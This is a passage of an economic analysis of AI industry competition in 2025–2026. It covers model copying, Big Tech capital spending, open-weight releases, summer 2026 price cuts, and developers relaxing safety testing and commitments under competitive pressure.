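Reinforcement learning is a simpler explanation than copying for frequent small releases, because a developer can now improve a model substantially without repeating pretraining. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026), for example, describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with further post-training. A developer would also choose frequent small releases if copying made large steps unprofitable, as in the earlier payoff example. But Anthropic's releases became more frequent in the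 summer of 2025, about six months before it publicly accused three Chinese companies of copying Claude.

R1 may also have sped up the race because DeepSeek published a working recipe for reasoning models, which any developer could use to improve its own models more often. Any such speedup would be due to open publication and would have happened even if DeepSeek had copied nothing.

### Spending after R1 and K3

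Nvidia's shares fell 16.9% on 27 January 2025, erasing $589 billion of its market value. No company had ever lost so much in a day, according to *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025). Investors feared that if DeepSeek could train a strong model cheaply, American companies would need fewer chips.

Within two weeks, the four largest American buyers, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, announced that they would spend more. Sundar Pichai of Google argued that DeepSeek's techniques would increase demand for AI by making it cheaper to use (The Irish Times, *Big Tech lines up over $300bn in AI spending for 2025*, 2025). The table shows the four companies' combined capital spending, most of which now goes on data centres and chips. The figures up to 2025 come from The Irish Times, and those for 2026 come from Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026).

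| Year | When the companies gave the figure | Combined spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | After the year ended | $151 billion |
| 2024 | After the year ended | $246 billion |
| 2025 | Early 2025, after R1 | Over $320 billion planned |
| 2026 | Early 2026 | Over $640 billion planned |
| 2026 | July 2026 | $720–745 billion planned |
| 2026 | October 2026 | $720–740 billion planned |

Spending had grown by 63% in 2024, before R1. At that rate, it would have reached about $400 billion in 2025 and $650 billion in 2026. Plans in early 2026 almost exactly matched that trend, and plans in October were 10% to 13% above it. One year's growth is a weak basis for a forecast, but these figures show no sign that R1 greatly raised or lowered spending.

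Stargate, a $500 billion plan to build data centres for OpenAI, was not a response to R1 either. OpenAI and its partners SoftBank and Oracle (Fortune, 2025) announced it on 21 January, one day after R1's release and six days before Nvidia's shares fell. A project of that size takes more than a day to negotiate.

K3 caused less alarm in the markets. Gordon reports that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC fell 7% the next day and SoftBank 9%, but investors were already selling chip shares before K3 appeared. Zhipu fell almost 30%, because K3 also threatened other Chinese developers. Liu (2026) reports in *Another 'DeepSeek moment'?* that analysts still expected demand for computing power to rise.

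The companies raised their 2026 plans by roughly $80 billion between the start of the year and July. Part of that increase came before K3. Alphabet raised its plan by $5 billion in April, and its finance chief credited strong demand for its cloud services (Fortune, 2026). Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

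### Why developers give models away

A developer that publishes its model's weights lets rivals use them for free, but it may gain more than it loses. Mark Zuckerberg argued this in an open letter in July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1 405B. He wrote that giving a model away cost Meta little revenue because it did not sell access to its models, and that a popular open model would keep Meta from depending on a competitor's closed one. He added that closing models would not prevent China from obtaining them, because most technology companies could not stop a determined spy.

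The mutual-vulnerability argument also starts from the premise that developers cannot protect their models. Zuckerberg accepted that premise but concluded that Meta should publish its models rather than negotiate limits with rivals.

Chinese developers had further reasons to publish. A foreign company unwilling to send its data to Beijing can run open weights on its own machines. According to Gordon, Chinese developers also accept low profits to win market share and make their models a standard. Xi Jinping endorsed open release at a Shanghai conference the day after K3's launch. The planned release of its weights most clearly distinguished K3 from the best American models, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*.

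OpenAI changed course after R1. Altman said the company had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a new open-source strategy (Fortune, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’*, 2025). In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. It said it wanted to make AI more accessible to smaller organisations and poorer countries. Altman told CNBC that another major factor was that the world would otherwise have built mostly on Chinese open models.

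OpenAI's release of gpt-oss is better evidence of a reaction to R1 than its release of o3-mini. It followed R1, Altman gave Chinese competition as a reason, and OpenAI had not released an open-weight language model for six years. But gpt-oss did not advance the frontier. OpenAI released the stronger GPT-5 two days later and kept its weights private.

### What open weights add to copying

Open weights expose the probabilities and reasoning traces that an API usually hides, and they let a rival continue training from the point where the developer stopped. Kimi K2.5, for example, is free to download. Based on Epoch AI's estimates, training it would have cost about $10 million at DeepSeek-V3's cost per calculation, excluding failed experiments and salaries.

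The developer also cannot ban a user or take the model back. This became a selling point in June 2026, when US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5. Days later, Zhipu announced GLM-5.2 with a post arguing that access to frontier AI should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules".

Open weights also lower prices, because other companies can sell access to the model without having paid for the research. Ameya Karnitkar, co-founder of the measurement company Larridin, told Gordon that such a host pays only for chips and energy. But few customers could host K3 themselves, because its 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each, which requires at least 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory apiece.

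### American products on Chinese models

Several American companies have confirmed that they use Chinese open models. Cursor acknowledged in March 2026 that its coding agent Composer 2 ran on Kimi K2.5, according to Gordon. Andy Fang, DoorDash's chief technology officer, said the company was moving "lower-level work" to Kimi and getting better quality at a lower cost. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that its customer service agent relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen.

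American developers have also used Chinese models to help train their own. Thinking Machines did so with Kimi K2.5, and Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Meta was using Qwen and other open models to train its next model.

In the week K3 launched, the five most-used models on OpenRouter were all from Chinese companies. OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers can easily switch between models. Its customers are unusually free to choose by price, so the ranking is a poor guide to the choices of businesses that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

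Open models let more companies compete. Cursor, for instance, can build its own coding model on an open one, without paying for pretraining, and compete with Anthropic's Claude Code. That puts pressure on Anthropic to improve Claude or charge less for it. But companies that build on someone else's model may do less basic research, so open models could speed up or slow down progress at the frontier.

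### The retreat from open release

Meta, once the leading American advocate of open weights, kept its Muse models closed in 2026. Zuckerberg had warned the previous summer that Meta would need to be careful about what it published, because more capable models carried new safety risks. Meta's commercial interests had also changed. According to Fitzgerald, Meta told investors in October 2026 that it expected to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, which would allow Muse to become profitable. Zuckerberg had argued in 2024 that Meta could afford to give models away because it did not make money by selling them. That argument is weaker for a model that Meta expects to earn a profit.

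Some Chinese developers have also held back their best models. In 2025, Alibaba published the weights of many smaller Qwen3 models but sold access to the largest, Qwen3-Max, only through its API. Three days after K3's launch, Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max and promised to release its weights. K3 may have prompted this move back towards openness.

Moonshot released K3's weights 11 days after launching the model, and promised to release K3.1 Pro's 12 days after launch. The delay is a compromise between selling a model and publishing it. Until the weights are released, customers can buy the model only from Moonshot, so no other host can undercut its price.

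### Did copying bring prices down?

American developers cut prices several times in the summer of 2026, as the table shows. Prices are for a million tokens of output.

| Date in 2026 | Price change | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|
| 14 July | Altman offers to sell at a quarter of Fable 5's price | Competition with Anthropic |
| 16 July | Moonshot launches K3 at $15, against $50 for Fable 5 | – |
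| 30 July | OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 Luna from $6 to $1.20 and Terra from $15 to $12 | Efficiency |
| 13 August | Google launches Gemini 3.7 Flash at half its predecessor's price | – |
| 21 August | OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 Sol from $30 to $20 for three months | Efficiency |
| August | Anthropic cancels a 50% increase for Claude Sonnet 5 | Predictable costs for customers |

*Kimi涨价、OpenAI降价* (2026), a Chinese commentary published by Huxiu, reports the August changes and attributes them mainly to competition from cheap Chinese models and among American developers.

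The price war began before K3 launched. Caixin's *OpenAI发布GPT-5.6 降价开启美国大模型价格战* (2026) used the term "price war" in June, when OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. Chang's *Sam Altman signals OpenAI price war* (2026) reported Altman's offer the day before the launch. Chinese models were already a source of pressure, but Altman named Anthropic.

K3 probably added to the pressure. OpenAI cut the price of Luna and Terra only three weeks after GPT-5.6's general release, while developers often wait months to cut prices, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). iFeng's *OpenAI大幅降低两款GPT-5.6模型价格* (2026) reported that Google also advertised its new Gemini 3.6 Flash as costing less per task than K3.

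OpenAI's own explanation, in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), is that its models had become cheaper to run. GPT-5.6 Sol had helped rewrite the software that serves it, which lowered the cost by 20%. Other experiments made token generation over 15% more efficient. If these savings were separate, they reduced the cost of a token by about 30%:

0.80 / 1.15 ≈ 0.70

A similar saving on Terra would more than cover its 20% price cut. Luna's 80% cut would need much larger savings, unless OpenAI accepted a smaller profit on each token. Efficiency lets a company cut prices, but without competitors it could keep the savings, so efficiency and competition probably both explain the cuts.

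Copying has a less direct effect on prices. Distillation reduces the cost of developing a model, but the price of a token depends mainly on the cost of running the model and the seller's margin. Chinese models are cheap partly because of efficient designs and inexpensive electricity. Chinese prices were also rising at the time. K3's output tokens cost over three and a half times as much as its predecessor's, according to Huxiu, and DeepSeek had announced price increases too.

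### Does copying discourage research?

Copying could also slow frontier development if developers expect to earn too little from new models to pay for the research. Spending figures show no sign of this so far. Fitzgerald reports that the four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and thinks a trillion dollars is likely for 2027.

But capital spending is an imperfect test. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out computing power, so they can earn money whether customers run Kimi or Claude. Copying would hurt them less than a company that only sells its own models. In February 2025, after R1's release, SoftBank was still discussing a $25 billion investment in OpenAI at a valuation of $260 billion, which suggests that this investor still thought frontier research could be profitable.

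OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, argues in *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) that cheaper AI attracts more users, whose payments fund more research. That works only if usage grows enough to make up for the lower prices. After an 80% cut, customers must buy five times as many tokens to bring in the same revenue.

The four companies' finances show signs of strain. Their combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, fell to $62 billion over the year to September 2026, from $209 billion a year earlier, mainly because of the spending itself. If competition from cheap models also held down their revenue, they might eventually have to cut back. However, investors worry about companies falling behind as well as about overspending. Microsoft's shares had fallen 21% in 2026 by late July over fears that it was losing ground despite its heavy spending, according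 to Fortune (2026).

### Safety testing under competition

The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models for safety, compared with several months for earlier ones. People familiar with the matter blamed competitive pressure. The newspaper named Meta, Google and xAI as rivals, but not DeepSeek. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient.

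The same month, OpenAI revised its safety framework to allow weaker requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to check first that any change would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and to announce it. A company that distilled a dangerous ability from an American model and published the weights without safeguards would give OpenAI grounds to relax its requirements.

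In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training more powerful models if it could not guarantee adequate safety measures in advance. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". He was describing competition in general, and Anthropic's closest competitors were American.

K3 also put pressure on the US government's safety controls. In June, officials had restricted Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 over safety concerns. On the day K3 launched, Fortune suggested that the government might loosen these controls to keep American companies ahead, or take a harder line against Chinese developers.
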